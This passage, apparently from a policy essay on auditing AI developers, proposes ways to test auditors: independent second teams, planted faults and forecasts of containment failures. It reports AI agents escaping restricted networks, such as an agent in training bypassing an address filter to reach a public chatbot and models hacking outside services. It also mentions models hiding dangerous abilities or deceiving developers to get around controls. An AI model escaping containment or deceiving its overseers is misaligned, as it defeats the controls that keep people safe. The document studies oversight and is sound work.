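Several studies found that injuries fell somewhat more at certified or inspected workplaces than at similar ones, although the Danish study found no such effect. AI audits may also reduce ordinary harm, since an outside visit gives managers a reason to fix faults they already know about. But the size of the effect in those studies can't be assumed for AI, because safety managers have known for decades how to guard a machine or stack goods safely, whereas AI developers have no equally reliable remedy for a model that behaves in unintended ways. Audits will probably help most with conventional computer security, where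 auditors have established methods.

Selection into voluntary schemes will also complicate studies of AI audits, and researchers will find it even harder to correct. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have ongoing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. The Alberta researchers could match thousands of certified firms with similar uncertified ones, but nobody can do that with ten developers. Illinois's mandate will reduce selection among the large developers, as compulsory accreditation did among Danish hospitals, but it will also leave no unaudited large developers for comparison.

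**Low agreement between auditors.** Auditors of AI developers will probably agree with each other no more than auditors in hazardous industries do. Even the two experienced auditors who had helped design their checklist often disagreed about how to score it, and AI auditors don't yet have an accepted checklist. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own methods and measures, which should help them find unexpected problems but will make their results harder to compare. Two teams that run the same automated tests on the same model should agree much more closely.

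**Payment by the audited company.** Auditors have an incentive to please their clients in any industry, so this finding applies to AI developers too. Illinois forbids making the auditor's payment depend on the result, and it bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. But the developer still hires the auditor, who could lose next year's contract over a harsh report. The reform that made auditors in Gujarat more honest stopped plants from choosing their own auditors.

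The small number of developers makes the problem worse. Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies in the White House agreement would get at least a sixth of its fees, about 17%, from one of them, so it would need other kinds of clients to meet either limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay instead, but they don't recommend one because there is little evidence on which works best.

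AI auditors also depend on developers for access. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing finding may worry that the developer will deny it access to the next model. The Illinois law guarantees access for the required audit, but not for other evaluations.

Managers at Texas City had plenty of warnings but left many of the problems unfixed. The same could easily happen at an AI developer, because fixing a safety problem may delay a release. A developer can also retire a model before correcting its faults, which closes the audit finding on paper even if the next model has the same fault. Auditors should therefore repeat the failed test on the new model. Publishing the audit reports should put some pressure on Illinois developers to fix problems, as long as the redactions don't hide which findings are overdue.

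**Good records on minor harms.** This finding also applies to AI, because different safeguards prevent minor harms and catastrophes there too. A developer can receive few complaints about harmful answers because it filters them well, yet poorly protect its model weights, the files that contain the trained model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters.

### Two teams at the same company

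Researchers could learn a lot about AI audits without waiting for a catastrophe. One simple test is to have two teams audit the same developer without seeing each other's results. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking audit quality by having a second auditor repeat the audit with the same access. Both teams should visit at about the same time, because the company may otherwise change between audits.

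Comparing only the teams' overall scores would not show much. If the true correlation between those scores were 0.7, a study of ten developers would typically give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. The researchers should instead compare the teams' judgments of each requirement. With 100 requirements at each of ten developers, they would have 1,000 pairs of judgments, although pairs from the same developer would not be fully independent.

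The two lists of findings can also show roughly how much both teams missed:

1. The first team finds 30 faults and the second finds 24, of which 12 are on both lists.
2. The second team therefore found 12 of the first team's 30 faults, or 40%.
3. If it also found 40% of all the faults, the company has 24/0.4, or 60.
4. The teams found 42 different faults between them, so about 18 remain.

Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones, so the true number is probably higher than 60.

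Two AAL-1 audits at each of ten developers would cost an estimated $6 million to $12 million. That would be a reasonable price for learning whether audit results depend mainly on the company or on the auditor.

### Planted faults

Two teams can agree and both be wrong. To measure accuracy, someone has to know the right answer, as the engineers who repeated the pollution readings in Gujarat did. For a process audit, one way to know the answer is to plant the faults:

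1. An oversight body and a few trusted employees choose 20 harmless faults. Examples are a safety alert that goes to a former employee, a training run with no recorded approval, and a copy of a model that they have trained to hide a dangerous ability.
2. They put the faults in place shortly before the audit and keep a sealed list.
3. The auditors know that some audits contain planted faults, but not which ones.
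4. After the audit, the oversight body compares the report with the list. It waits to see whether managers correct the reported faults before revealing which ones were planted.

If the auditors find 14 of the 20, their estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 88%. Ten audits with the same result would narrow the interval to roughly 63% to 76%. The last step would also show whether the company acts on the auditors' findings.

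The planted faults must not weaken any real safeguard, and regulators would have to agree to the false records beforehand. The oversight body should also count false alarms, because auditors could otherwise score well by reporting everything that looked odd. A bigger limitation is that people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of. Auditors who find all 20 might still miss an unfamiliar hazard, as almost everyone at Longford did. But if auditors missed most of the planted faults, their clean reports would be weak evidence of safety.

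Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AAL-4, where testers would attack the monitoring systems that auditors rely on. Planted faults would be useful well before AAL-4, because companies will use the lower levels first.

### Forecasting events like OpenAI's September incident

Auditors could also forecast precursor events, such as one at OpenAI on September 20, 2026. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes how an AI agent in training, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the system that filters internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. The pause lasted until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

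OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. An auditor who only read the safety case might have approved it, since it addressed the hazard. Asking when someone had last tried to get out of the restricted network, and then watching them try again, would have given the auditor a better chance of finding the gap. This is like testing a plant's gas detectors instead of only checking that they are installed.

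Before such an event, auditors could write down the probability that a model in training would reach the internet without permission in the next three months. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An auditor who said 70% before the September incident would have scored 0.09, and one who said 20% would have scored 0.64. If there had been no incident, they would have scored 0.49 and 0.04.

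A single forecast reveals little about an auditor's skill, but auditors could make many. Forecasting eight kinds of event at ten developers every quarter would produce 320 forecasts a year. Suppose auditors give 240 of these a 5% probability and the other 80 a 25% probability. If they are right, about 12 events will happen in the first group and 20 in the second. Chance alone would almost never produce such a large difference in rates, so a year or two of forecasts might be enough to show that auditors can tell which events are more likely. It would take longer if one weak control often caused several events at the same company.

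Auditors would also have to beat forecasts based on public information, just as bank examiners' ratings had to compete with published accounts. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anyone who had read this news could have guessed that another containment failure was fairly likely. OpenAI announced new safeguards in August, so a useful auditor would have been able to say how much they reduced the risk.

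An auditor's forecast can turn out wrong because the company heeded the warning and fixed the problem. Auditors could therefore give two probabilities, one if the company makes the recommended correction and one if it doesn't. Researchers would then score the one that applied.

Reporting is a harder problem. Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the theft of a model or loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It isn't clear that the September incident would qualify. Better monitoring can also make a company look more dangerous because it finds more incidents, as with small leaks at a plant. Auditors would therefore need to agree on broader definitions and search the companies' logs themselves.

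Success would show that auditors can recognize weak containment, but not that they can predict a catastrophe. No AI catastrophe has occurred to compare these precursors with, so the case for using them depends on reasoning about causes. That case is fairly good for containment failures, because a model would probably have to get past its restrictions before it could escape its developer's control.

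### Would audits mostly reassure people?

Skeptics can argue that audits of AI organizations will reassure people more than they protect them. Auditors in other industries often ended up checking paperwork, which AI companies will be able to produce to a high standard. Once a company knows what auditors measure, it may improve its results on those measures instead of its safety. A clean report could then make things worse if lawmakers or customers relaxed because of it, just as Esso's good audit may have reassured its managers before the Longford explosion.

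Supporters of auditing share some of these worries. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" or "rubber stamping". But one of their two main reasons for auditing is to give investors and customers more confidence in AI, and they note that a good result could help a company defend itself in court. These uses make a false pass more harmful. They propose stating clearly what each level of audit can't detect and having an independent body inspect the auditors. These measures would help experts, but the history of financial auditing suggests that the public will still read more into a clean report than the auditors intended.

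Supporters can also reply that without audits, outsiders often have to take the company's word. Outsiders can test a public product, but they can't see whether the company uses a more dangerous model internally, how well it protects its model weights, or whether managers overruled the safety staff.

Testing models directly has an advantage over auditing processes, because tests examine what the model does instead of what the company says about it. Skeptics might therefore prefer to spend the money on tests. At Davis-Besse, a physical inspection found the corrosion that years of good ratings had missed. But tests miss things too. In July 2026, OpenAI restored limited access to an internal model after pausing its use over safety failures. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that monitoring during internal use had revealed behavior that tests before deployment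 had missed. A process audit can also check whether anyone is watching the model at work and whether anyone has the authority to stop it, which tests of the model can't show.

A skeptic could answer that monitoring caught the problem, so no audit was necessary. Expertise is also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at the specialist organizations that evaluate the safety of advanced AI. Having these experts read committee minutes would leave them less time to look for ways around a model's safeguards.

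This is a good argument against long audits that consist mainly of reviewing documents and interviewing managers. It is weaker against a short audit that checks whether monitoring works, whether the company tested all its risky models, and whether it acted on the results. Accountants and security specialists could do some of that work, leaving the model experts free for testing.

The planted-fault experiment could help decide how to divide money between testing models and auditing the organization. Two teams would have the same total budget. One would test only the models, and the other would also audit the organization. If the second team found few faults that the first had missed, and missed more of the dangerous faults in the models, the skeptics would have a strong case for spending the money on direct tests.
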